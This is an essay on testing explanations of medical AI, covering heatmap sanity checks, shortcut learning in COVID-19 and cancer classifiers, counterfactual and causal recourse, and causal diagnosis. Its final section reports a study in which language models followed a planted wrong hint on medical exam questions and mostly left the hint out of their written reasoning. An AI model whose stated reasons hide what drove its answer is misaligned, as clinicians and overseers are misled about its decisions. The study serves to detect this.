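Adding the grids together also loses the information about which pattern was present. Suppose a model detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. At one position, a grid that responds to the edge of a collapsed lung has value 2 and weight 0.5, while a grid that responds to plastic tubing has value 3 and weight 1. The heat there is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4, and three quarters of it comes from the tubing. The doctor sees a bright patch on the collapsed lung, but she can't look up how much of the heat came from each pattern, because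 the grids in a real network have no labels.

Reliance on tubing is a realistic worry in models that detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), because doctors treat the condition by draining air from the chest through a tube. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, cites studies in which detectors relied on these chest drains. Since doctors insert the drains after they find the condition, such a model would be least reliable for undiagnosed patients, who need it most. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease itself.

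Some shortcuts are spread over the whole scan, so a highlighted patch on a heatmap cannot represent them. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, show that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can serve as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19.

### Randomising the model

If a heatmap explains a model, it should change when someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

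The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original after much of the network had been randomised, but a bird in one of the photographs was still recognisable, so someone judging by eye could have accepted the heatmap.

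The failures may be partly due to the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one model trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the object each model was trained to name. When a picture contains only one object, almost any method will highlight it, whatever the model has learned.

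The randomisation test can therefore rule out a heatmap method that ignores the model, although a failure needs further checking. A pass shows only that the heatmap depends on the model in some way. The test is easy to run, so a hospital can reasonably expect a manufacturer to have run it.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps from seven methods with reference outlines that two radiologists drew around ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Three other radiologists drew a second set of outlines to measure how closely experts agree. The researchers scored overlap as the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

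Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. Its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than theirs, which is a more lenient measure. Results were worst for small findings and complicated shapes, and for lung lesions the overlap was 76.2% lower. On two findings, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the radiologists did.

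The most instructive results are for medical devices visible on the X-rays, which the model recognised almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Yet the overlap between the heatmap and the outline of the device was only 0.163, and the heatmap's hottest point fell inside the outline just 36% of the time. Either the model recognised the devices from something else in the X-ray, or it used the devices and the heatmap was wrong. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

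Good overlap is also ambiguous, because a method that only traced anatomy would match the outline of an enlarged heart no matter what the model had used. Comparison with outlines therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an overlap of 0.72 on 912 images, which is an impressive result for finding tumours but does not establish that the model's output depended on them.

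In *PulmoX-Net*, a study of chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps. They judged that 95 matched the expected region at least partly and that 9 showed visible attention to artefacts. At least four heatmaps therefore did both, and a heatmap alone cannot show which of the two regions the model's prediction depended on. The review also covered only correctly classified scans, so it left out the errors that a shortcut may have caused.

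### Covering regions and retraining

In occlusion, a tester covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the model's score changes. RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times and ranks pixels by how high the score is when they stay visible. Both methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so an outsider can use them on a commercial product whose workings are secret.

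Testers can check a heatmap from any other method in a similar way. For a deletion curve, they remove pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and plot the score as it falls. For an insertion curve, they start from a blank or blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall or rise much faster than it does with randomly chosen pixels.

Whatever replaces the missing pixels can also affect the model's score. A scan with a black square in it is unlike anything in the training data, and nobody knows in advance how the model will respond. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black square over a healthy lung might raise the score for a collapsed lung. The change in the score then reflects both the loss of the tissue and the addition of the square.

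Innani and colleagues recommend more realistic changes, such as blurring the region, filling it with neighbouring tissue or varying the stain colour on a microscope slide. They also recommend testing several mask sizes, because a large mask can remove several features at once. These changes are better than a black square but not neutral. Blurring a tumour still leaves a blob of about the same size, and filled-in tissue is only a guess at what a healthy patient's scan would show. The tester should make the same change to other regions of the same size. If the score falls as much there, the fall is weak evidence that the tumour itself affected the score.

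In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to deal with the unfamiliar blanks. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new model on what is left and measures the loss of accuracy. Because the new model is trained on images with blanks, unfamiliarity with them no longer lowers its accuracy.

However, retraining creates a different model from the one being explained. Suppose that cancer is visible both as a tumour and as a swollen lymph node, and the original model used only the tumour. If the tumour is removed from the images, the new model will learn to use the lymph node, and accuracy may hardly fall even though the heatmap correctly highlighted the tumour. Retraining can help a developer choose between heatmap methods, but it can't support a claim about why the original model gave one patient a high score.

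### Finding the pixels that are enough

Covering one region at a time has the same weakness as deleting one entry at a time from a patient's record. If a scan shows two tumours and either is enough for the score, covering one leaves the score unchanged, so both appear irrelevant. ReX, the tool that picked out an eyeball in CHAI's brain-cancer example, avoids this by searching for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the model's answer. Hana Chockler and colleagues based ReX on a formal definition of an actual cause.

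ReX divides the image into a few parts and covers them in different combinations. It then subdivides the parts that affected the model's answer and repeats the process until it has a ranking of the pixels. Finally, it starts from a fully covered image and uncovers pixels in ranked order until the model gives its original answer. The uncovered pixels are the explanation.

This produces the precise claim that these pixels are sufficient for the model's classification, and anyone with access to the model can check it in a single run. But the pixels may not be necessary, because the same scan may contain several sufficient sets. When ReX covered everything except the eyeball, the model classified the scan as brain cancer. To find out whether the model needed the eyeball in the full scan, a tester would have to replace only the eyeball and run the model again. An image that is almost entirely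 covered is also even less like the training data than one with a single hole.

### Changing one attribute

The most informative test uses a realistic image that differs from the original in one respect. Sometimes the test requires no special software. DeGrave describes a skin-cancer system with European approval that relied partly on the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. Investigators discovered this by marking skin with the ink and comparing the system's outputs before and after.

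When nobody can make the change by hand, researchers can train a generative model to make it. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a method that freezes a trained classifier and then trains an image generator, StylEx, to produce versions of an image in which one visual attribute that influences the classifier is stronger or weaker. Experts from several fields then try to identify each attribute and explain why it might matter. The researchers tried the method on classifiers for eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that predicts a patient's race from an X-ray.

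An edit meant to change one attribute of an image may change several. If older patients in the data have more pacemakers, a generator that makes a patient look older might also add a pacemaker. Innani and colleagues warn that it is hard to generate altered tissue that remains biologically possible. An expert therefore has to check what changed in the image before anyone draws a conclusion from the new score.

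### The COVID-19 models and later audits

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 very well on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar models on similar data. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single American hospital, while the 408 positive ones came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Anything that distinguished the two sources would also predict the disease. For comparison, the researchers assembled a second dataset of 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays from one region of Spain.

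On new X-rays from the dataset used to train them, the models scored above 0.99. On the other dataset they scored between 0.70 and 0.76, losing about 47% to 60% of their advantage over guessing. DeGrave reports the same pattern for nine other network designs, including some that other teams built for COVID-19.

Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the markers labeling the patient's left or right side, which suggested that the model was relying partly on features outside the lungs. The style of these markers differed between the sources of the images. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size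 instead, only four had a larger effect on the negative X-ray, and none did on the positive one. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

These numbers come from individual X-rays, so they do not show how often the markers determined the output. But they are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps, because the researchers changed one thing, measured the effect and compared it with a control.

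The researchers also trained a generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It altered the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders of the image. The models reliably reversed their classifications of the altered X-rays. The changes together were therefore enough to flip the output, but finding out which ones mattered requires testing each separately, with tests such as the marker swap.

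Testing a model at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body. A COVID-19 model that exploited either cue might therefore do well on both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they inferred it from their other results rather than measuring it directly. The developers of earlier COVID-19 models could easily have missed the problem, since DeGrave and colleagues found that they had published only one to three heatmaps each.

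*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023) extended this work to classifiers that distinguish melanoma from similar-looking skin lesions. Dermatologists examined generated images to identify the features that influenced the classifiers. DeGrave reports that the classifiers relied partly on detailed features that dermatologists use, but often also on medically irrelevant ones, including photographic artefacts. Both kinds can appear in the same part of an image, where a heatmap could not separate them.

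A shortcut can even be a real property of the tumour. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports on a University of Warwick study of more than 8,000 samples from patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. A model meant to detect a mutation in the BRAF gene might rely partly on microsatellite instability, another genetic feature that often accompanies it. The researchers therefore tested models within groups of similar patients, such as those whose tumours all had this instability, and accuracy fell substantially. The models reached just over 80% accuracy for some tasks, compared with about 75% using tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess.

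A heatmap would probably not have raised suspicion in the BRAF case, because signs of the instability are in the tumour. Covering the tumour could have lowered the score, just as it would for a model that detected the mutation itself. To find this kind of shortcut, a tester has to compare patients who all have the instability but differ in whether they have the mutation.

### What pathologists mean by causal validity

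Innani and colleagues, who surveyed more than 100 studies of AI for tissue slides, want developers to test heatmaps as well as display them. They call an explanation causally valid if the feature it highlights influences the model's prediction, which a tester has to establish by changing the image. They distinguish this from causability, Holzinger's term for how well an explanation supports an expert's causal understanding. In one of their examples, a model predicts survival with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from a pattern of dead tissue that pathologists already associate with a poor outcome. An explanation that highlights this pattern has both properties. If the model relied on the edge of the slide instead, an explanation that highlighted the edge could be causally valid but would have no causability.

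This definition explicitly concerns only the model, so it amounts to faithfulness. In ordinary use, "causal validity" could cover any causal claim with the right kind of evidence, including one about a patient or an injury. A hospital could therefore misread a report that certifies a heatmap as causally valid. Altering the dead tissue on the glioblastoma slide can show that the tissue affects the model's survival prediction, but not that it affects how long the patient lives.

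Innani and colleagues recommend reporting at least one method based on gradients and one based on changing the image, and describing any disagreement between them. They would also require more evidence for riskier uses. A heatmap might be enough for a tool that only sorts slides before a pathologist reads them, while high-risk uses should require several methods and tests at different hospitals. Computing time is an obstacle, because the more rigorous methods can take hours on a single slide.

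### A tumour heatmap that fails its test

Suppose a model gives a lung scan a cancer score of 0.92, and the heatmap is bright exactly where the tumour is. An assessor replaces the tumour with tissue that matches its surroundings, and the score becomes 0.91. In a comparable case, Innani and colleagues conclude that the model is using something else and that the explanation is misleading. The assessor has good reason to distrust the heatmap, but should do more tests before deciding what the model uses. Here are the invented results for three possible models when the assessor also replaces a scanner label in the corner:

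| Image | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Tumour replaced | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Label replaced | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Both replaced | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

Model A needed the label and hardly used the tumour. For model B, either the tumour or the label was enough, so replacing one at a time hid the effect of both. Model C needed neither. It may have used something spread over the whole scan, such as sharpness, or the replacement may have left a trace of the tumour, such as a displaced blood vessel. The assessor could test these possibilities by changing the sharpness and by replacing a larger area.

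For all three models, the score would not have been clearly lower without the tumour. The hospital should therefore not file the heatmap as the reason for its decision. A radiologist can still see the tumour, so these results do not mean that the patient is healthy. For models A and B, the assessor should next add the label to scans of healthy patients. If a model's scores rise, the hospital should stop using that model until the developer has fixed it.

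The assessor could write, "When I replaced the tumour with healthy-looking tissue and altered nothing else, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.91. The heatmap is therefore not evidence that this output depended on the tumour."

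## Using counterfactuals and causal models to guide treatment

An assessor can replace a tumour in a scan and see how the score changes. Software can also work backwards from a preferred score, searching for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. The result is a counterfactual explanation, such as "if you had weighed 15 kg less, your score would have been 15". The search uses no information about how the patient's body works, so the explanation may be poor medical advice.

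### Searching for the smallest change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand an automated decision that affects them, contest it, or get a different one next time. These explanations don't require anyone to describe the inside of the model. Each one gives new values for some of the inputs, holds the others constant, and states the score that would have resulted.

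If x is the person's record, f the model and y′ the score they want, the search looks for the record x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the target score, and the program raises λ until the miss is small enough. The second term measures how far x′ is from the real record. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

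where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k, the distance from the median within which half of all people lie. Dividing by it makes a change cheaper in a variable on which people differ a lot. Adding up plain differences instead of squared ones favours explanations that change only one or two variables, which are easier to read.

Here is an invented example. A clinic scores patients on excess weight W, in kilograms, and systolic blood pressure B:

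score = 0.5W + 0.5(B − 130)

A man with W = 20 and B = 155 scores 10 + 12.5 = 22.5, and the clinic considers 15 acceptable. Lowering either his weight entry by 15 kg or his blood pressure entry by 15 points would bring his score to 15. If the median absolute deviation is 10 kg for weight and 8 points for blood pressure, the two changes have distances of 1.5 and about 1.9, so the explanation he gets is the weight change. At a clinic whose patients varied more in blood pressure, he could get the other explanation. Which change counts as "smallest" depends on the spread of the data, not on which change is easier or healthier.

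Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in a network that predicted law students' grades. With an unscaled distance, the search mostly changed students' earlier grades, and with the scaled one it changed their entrance exam scores. For Black students it also changed their race to white, which was good evidence that race affected the prediction. But Wachter and colleagues point out that an explanation leaving race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

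In one medical example, a network predicted diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage from eight variables. The counterfactual explanation for one woman was that her score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. That may be exactly true of the network, but she can't directly set her insulin level, and the explanation doesn't show what would bring it to that value.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the variables as independent. One defence they give is that people can use the explanations to look for mistakes in their records, where a typing error in one field does not alter the others. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as claims about the model, but it does not cover the third aim, getting a different result next time, because a person who changes one thing about their life usually changes others too. They accept that medical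 professionals choosing an intervention may need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model.

### Acting on a counterfactual

Suppose that the man's weight affects his blood pressure, and that the equation is

B = 130 + W + U

where U stands for everything else that raises or lowers his blood pressure, such as salt and family history. Working out what would happen if he lost weight takes three steps:

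1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what we know about him. Since 155 = 130 + 20 + U, U must be 5.
2. Action: set W to the new value, in place of whatever used to determine his weight.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on weight, keeping U at 5.

His score is now 0.5W + 0.5(W + 5), or W + 2.5. It falls to 15 when W = 12.5, so he needs to lose 7.5 kg, half the 15 kg given in the counterfactual explanation.

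| Plan | Score if the other entry stayed the same | Score once weight acts on blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 15 kg | 15 | 7.5 |
| Lose 7.5 kg | 18.75 | 15 |
| Lower blood pressure by 15 points with tablets | 15 | 15 |

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proved a general version of this. Making the changes in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to give the promised result only if none of the model's other inputs depend on the ones the person changes. In the example, the tablets meet this condition because blood pressure does not affect weight, but weight loss does not meet it because weight affects blood pressure. Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the actions that change the output with the least effort, taking all their knock-on effects into account, instead of searching for the nearest record. In their example, a loan applicant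 earning $75,000 seems to need a salary of $100,000. A salary of $85,000 would be enough, because people in the example save 30% of what they earn, so a raise also increases their savings.

Advice that asks for too much effort is a milder failure than advice that falls short of the target. Suppose a patient needs to lose 7 points from a score that gives 8 points for smoking and half a point for each excess kilogram. Quitting would be enough if her weight stayed the same, but if she then gains 4 kg, her score drops by only 6 points and she misses the target, although quitting was probably the best thing she could have done.

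The figure of 7.5 kg depends on the assumption that each kilogram adds one point of blood pressure. If each kilogram adds b points, the man has to lose 15/(1 + b) kg, which is 10 kg when b is 0.5 and 15 kg when b is zero. Anyone who avoids causal models as speculative but treats the ordinary counterfactual explanation as advice is still making a causal assumption, that weight has no effect on blood pressure (b = 0).

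Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations are fully known, that there are no hidden common causes, and that a person's observed values exactly determine the background factors. Because of the last assumption, the man gets one number, whereas only a range was possible for the pneumonia patient in the first section.

### A lower score and better health

So far the causal model only connects the inputs to each other, so it can predict how weight loss would change the man's score but not whether it would make him less likely to have a stroke. If heavier patients in the clinic's records had more strokes only because they exercised less, dieting without exercising more would improve his score by more than it reduced his risk of stroke.

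König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, build their argument on this gap. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops would change a visitor's symptoms and therefore the prediction, but not the infection. A method that searches only for a better prediction may well recommend cough drops, even if it knows how all the inputs affect one another. König and colleagues instead add the real outcome Y to the causal model and look for the cheapest action a that makes

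P(Y is good after the action | do(a), what we know about the person)

high enough. Such a search never recommends changing a symptom, since symptoms are not causes of the disease.

They compared the methods on four simulated datasets, one of them modelled on a real Covid screening tool. On the three where people could game the model with little effort, both ordinary counterfactuals and the 2020 causal method improved the real outcome close to 0% of the time. The new method reliably improved it, though its recommendations took more effort. On the fourth dataset, where every input was a cause of the outcome, the 2020 method also improved the real outcome, but only in about half of cases. The simulations gave the methods the correct causal model, so the results show what the methods can achieve with knowledge that a clinic would first have to acquire.

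Advice that ignores causes can also make the model less accurate. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when many people follow such advice. People change the features that are easy to change, those features stop predicting the outcome, the developer retrains the model, and the old advice no longer works. The experiments used credit data, and credit applicants have an obvious motive to game their scores. Patients have less reason to deceive their own doctor, but staff on a hospital ward under pressure to reduce its risk scores might learn which entries lower them.

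Ordinary counterfactual explanations can still help people contest decisions, which König and colleagues distinguish from getting advice. An explanation for contesting a decision has to describe the model accurately, whereas advice has to reflect what would happen in the real world. If a man is refused entry to an event because the model associates his country of origin with Covid, he needs to know that a different country would have lowered his score. That gives him strong grounds for a complaint, even though it is useless as advice.

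A counterfactual explanation makes a causal claim about the model that is easy to check, but the same claim may not hold for the patient. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) misses this distinction when it concludes from a systematic review that the main counterfactual algorithms deliver spurious correlations instead of causes and effects. That warning is fair for claims about the patient, but not for claims about the model. *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* (2022) handles the distinction better. Its model predicts heart failure partly from how often a patient has been admitted to hospital, and the paper states that changing this input is a counterfactual only "from the model's perspective", since admissions do not cause heart failure. It also proposes rejecting a "what if" that is too rare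 among similar patients. If every patient in a group has a certain condition, the data can't show what would happen to that group without it.

### What a claim about treatment needs

When no trial exists, researchers have to estimate a treatment's effect from patient records. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes what this requires in the simple case where patients either get the treatment or don't. Researchers should first draw a diagram of what causes what, with clinicians' help, and then check several conditions against it.

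The first is that there is no unmeasured confounding. As in the pneumonia example, the data cannot confirm this, but researchers can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result, which is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose that 8% of patients on a drug die and 12% of similar patients without it. Perhaps the drug does nothing and doctors avoided giving it to frail patients, whose frailty nobody recorded. If frail patients die at a rate of 20% and others at 5%, frailty could explain the whole difference only if 20% of the treated patients were frail and 47% of the untreated ones. Doctors who worked on those wards can say whether that sounds likely. (The numbers are invented.)

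Overlap means that every kind of patient in the analysis could have either received the treatment or gone without it. If doctors give tablets to everyone with a blood pressure above 180, the records contain no untreated patients of this kind, and a flexible model will extrapolate to estimate how they would do without tablets. Researchers can test for overlap by training a model to predict who gets the treatment. Very accurate predictions mean there is little overlap, but inaccurate ones may mean either that treatment was close to random or that the model is poor, so Tjandra and colleagues also recommend asking the people who made the treatment decisions.

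The treatment must also be well defined, so that "treated" means the same thing for every patient. Different doses are an obvious problem, but the man in the clinic has a worse one, because "lose 7.5 kg" is not a treatment. He could lose the weight through exercise, surgery, a drug or an undiagnosed cancer, which would have very different effects on his risk of a stroke, and do(W = 12.5) does not specify which. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome either, which rules out a simple analysis of infections that spread between hospital beds.

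In target trial emulation, researchers write down the protocol of the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who could join, what each group would receive, when follow-up would start and which outcome they would measure. They then follow it as closely as the records allow. This prevents some errors that no statistical adjustment would fix. For example, a study might compare patients who started a drug within six months of diagnosis with patients who never did. Anyone who died in the second month, before starting the drug, falls into the second group, so the drug looks protective even if it is useless. In a trial, follow-up would start for both groups when patients were assigned to them. Emulation does not remove unmeasured confounding, though, because the patients in the records were not randomly assigned to treatment.

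Machine learning makes some mistakes easier to make, such as adjusting for a consequence of the treatment because it improves prediction. For example, adjusting for blood pressure measured after weight loss could hide part of the effect of weight loss on strokes, since weight loss may prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure. Small errors in predicted risk can also cause large errors in the estimated benefit. A common approach trains one model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, then subtracts their predictions. If the predicted risks are 9% and 12%, and each could be off by one percentage point, the benefit could be anywhere from one to five points. Tjandra and colleagues think methods that estimate the effect directly in a second step are more robust.

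Researchers also cannot check an estimated treatment effect directly, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment. They can at least run the analysis on a made-up treatment, or on a real one that experts know to be ineffective, and see whether it correctly finds no effect. Tjandra and colleagues conclude that results from patient records remain hypotheses for trials to test, even when the analysis passes all these checks.

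This seems right wherever a trial is possible. It is less helpful for questions that no ethics committee would allow a trial to test, such as how asthmatic patients with pneumonia would do without intensive care. A hospital that has to act on an estimate for such a question should keep the diagram, the sensitivity analysis and the names of the clinicians who judged the assumptions plausible. If the decision turns out badly, a reviewer can then challenge the recorded reasons without having to guess what they were.

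### Diagnosis as a causal question

Causal models can also help diagnose patients. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) argue that diagnostic software usually ranks diseases by how probable they are given the symptoms, whereas a doctor wants to find the disease that is causing them. In their example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. He may well have emphysema, since many elderly smokers do, but it probably isn't causing these symptoms, and angina might be.

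One of their two alternative rankings is expected disablement, the number of the patient's symptoms expected to disappear if the disease were cured. Suppose the smoker has a 60% chance of emphysema and a 30% chance of angina. Ranking by probability puts emphysema first. If curing emphysema would remove none of his symptoms, its expected disablement is zero. If curing angina, when he has it, would remove two of his three symptoms on average, its expected disablement is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so angina ranks first. The other ranking, expected sufficiency, counts the symptoms expected to remain if every other possible cause were removed. The two rankings gave almost identical results.

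The researchers tested the idea on 1,671 cases, each written by a doctor to represent a known disease. Forty-four other doctors diagnosed at least 50 cases each. They could list as many possible diseases as they liked for each case, and the software had to produce a list of the same length.

| | Cases in which the list included the true disease |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% |
| Software ranking by probability | 72.52% |
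| Software ranking by expected sufficiency | 77.26% |

The most convincing part of the study is that both versions of the software used the same disease model, so the gain of almost five percentage points came entirely from ranking diseases differently. The causal ranking placed the true disease higher in 24.7% of cases and lower in only 1.9%. The advantage was small for the top-ranked disease, at 2.5 percentage points, and larger further down the list, where doctors look for other diseases to rule out. It was also larger for rare diseases.

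The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence. Doctors wrote the cases from their knowledge of typical disease, and where possible matched the symptoms to those in the software's model. Real patients forget symptoms, have two diseases at once, or turn out to have nothing wrong with them. The paper nevertheless calls its results the first evidence that counterfactual reasoning is superior in "a complex real-world task". It originally declared no competing interests, but Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) disclosed in *Author Correction* that all three worked for Babylon Health, a digital health company. They also made the code and test data public.

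The method also needs a causal model that could not have come from data alone. Doctors and epidemiologists specified how hundreds of diseases, risk factors and symptoms are connected, and the equations assume that a disease can cause a symptom but never suppress one. Even with a perfect model, a doctor who knows that curing angina would remove two symptoms still needs evidence from trials to know which treatment would cure it.

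Later work uses the word "counterfactual" for different things. *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2023) looks for the earliest causes of one patient's illness, on the view that clinicians compare a patient with an imagined typical person. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) has AI agents remove or alter one clinical finding at a time and measure how much the probability of a diagnosis changes. Their instructions define a finding as "critical" if the probability shifts by more than 0.2. The result is a claim about the model, whereas Richens and colleagues make a claim about the patient by asking what would happen to the symptoms if the disease were removed. The newer method could help a doctor see which findings the agents relied on, though it has the usual weakness of tests that remove one thing at a time.

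### Does every explanation need the true causal model?

Amir-Hossein Karimi, who led the 2020 work on loans, argues more generally in a 2026 position paper that researchers disagree so much about explanations because they ignore the true causal model of whatever they are explaining, which would settle the matter. He reduces the field to six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate it, how the model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made this decision, and why the decision would have differed with another input. An answer is "accurate and complete" if it matches exactly what the true structural causal model implies.

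He then offers two theorems. The first is that, under standard assumptions such as no unmeasured confounders, the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions. This is uncontroversial, since a full set of equations and background probabilities determines every association, effect of intervention and counterfactual. The second is that the true model is also necessary, meaning that anyone who uses a model with even one different equation, or different probabilities for the background factors, will get at least one of the six answers wrong.

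The necessity theorem depends on the stated assumption that any two different causal models yield different answers to at least one of the six questions. Given this assumption, the theorem follows immediately. A wrong model differs from the true model, so it must yield a wrong answer to at least one question, because the true model's answers are correct by definition.

The assumption is not generally true. In the man's blood pressure equation, B = 130 + W + U, we can replace U with its negative, V, so that B = 130 + W − V and his V is −5. Every prediction about his weight, blood pressure and score stays the same under any intervention. Karimi could reply that the question about underlying factors distinguishes the two equations, because one answer mentions U and the other V. But answering that question means describing part of the causal model itself, so naturally it requires one. He does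 deal with a more serious case, in which two models fit the same data but differ in the direction of an arrow. Those models predict different effects for some intervention, so the six questions do distinguish them.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns someone who wants exact answers to all six questions at once, which hardly anyone does. A tester can find out whether the clinic's program would have given the man a score of 15 with a weight entry of 5 by running the program once, without knowing any physiology. Karimi distinguishes the causal model of the world from that of the AI system when he sorts the questions, but the theorems use a single model for everything. For instance, he warns in his proof that hidden confounders could distort an account of how the AI model turns inputs into outputs. That is a danger for someone who only watches the system in use, but a tester removes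 it by setting the inputs.

The developer of a neural network has its complete, true causal model, since the weights are the equations. This model is sufficient in Karimi's sense, but it explains nothing to a doctor. He agrees that a perfect pixel-level model would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people use, and he regards finding those concepts as half of the remaining work.

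Karimi answers the charge that all this is a tautology by saying that the theorems describe an ideal to approximate. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor theoretically possible, which researchers almost never have but aim for. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because researchers can test any two real classifiers on new patients to learn which is closer to the optimal one, but they can't test counterfactuals about individual patients this way, since one of the two outcomes is always missing. Trials can check average effects, and rerunning a model can check claims about its behavior. Beyond that, Karimi's ideal defines a correct explanation but provides no way to tell how far an actual explanation is from it.

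*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns, biases and anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge is needed depends on what the user wants to do. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends approximate causal models, built with experts and checked for how much their answers change when the assumptions do. The clinic could already follow this advice by telling the man that he probably needs to lose between 7.5 and 10 kg to reach the target score, and that this range assumes each kilogram adds between half a point and one point to his blood pressure.

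Karimi also reports an objection to structural causal models. People explain events with questions such as "What if a reasonable person had acted differently?", and "a reasonable person" is hard to write as the value of a variable. He treats this as an open problem. It matters for accountability because a doctor's liability can depend on the answer to that question, and solving the equations for a patient's blood pressure would not answer it.

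## Checking the reasons a language model writes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give reasons in ordinary words. A model might write, "She needs in-patient care because her blood pressure is low." This reads like a doctor's account of a decision, and a hospital could easily file it as one. But the model produces both the recommendation and the reason by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next word (or part of a word) from all the text so far, picking one and adding it to the text. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the reason matches what drove the recommendation.

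A reason that the model writes after its answer cannot have caused the answer. Many models write their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can affect the answer, because the model computes the answer from both the question and the reasoning. But the model may still reach its answer from the question without relying on the reasoning.

The sentence about blood pressure therefore makes two claims, one about the patient and one about the model. A doctor can check the first against medical knowledge, but only tests on the model can support the second.

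### Planting a hint

In the simplest test, researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the hint. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical licensing exam questions. The hint was a line naming a wrong option as correct. With it, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

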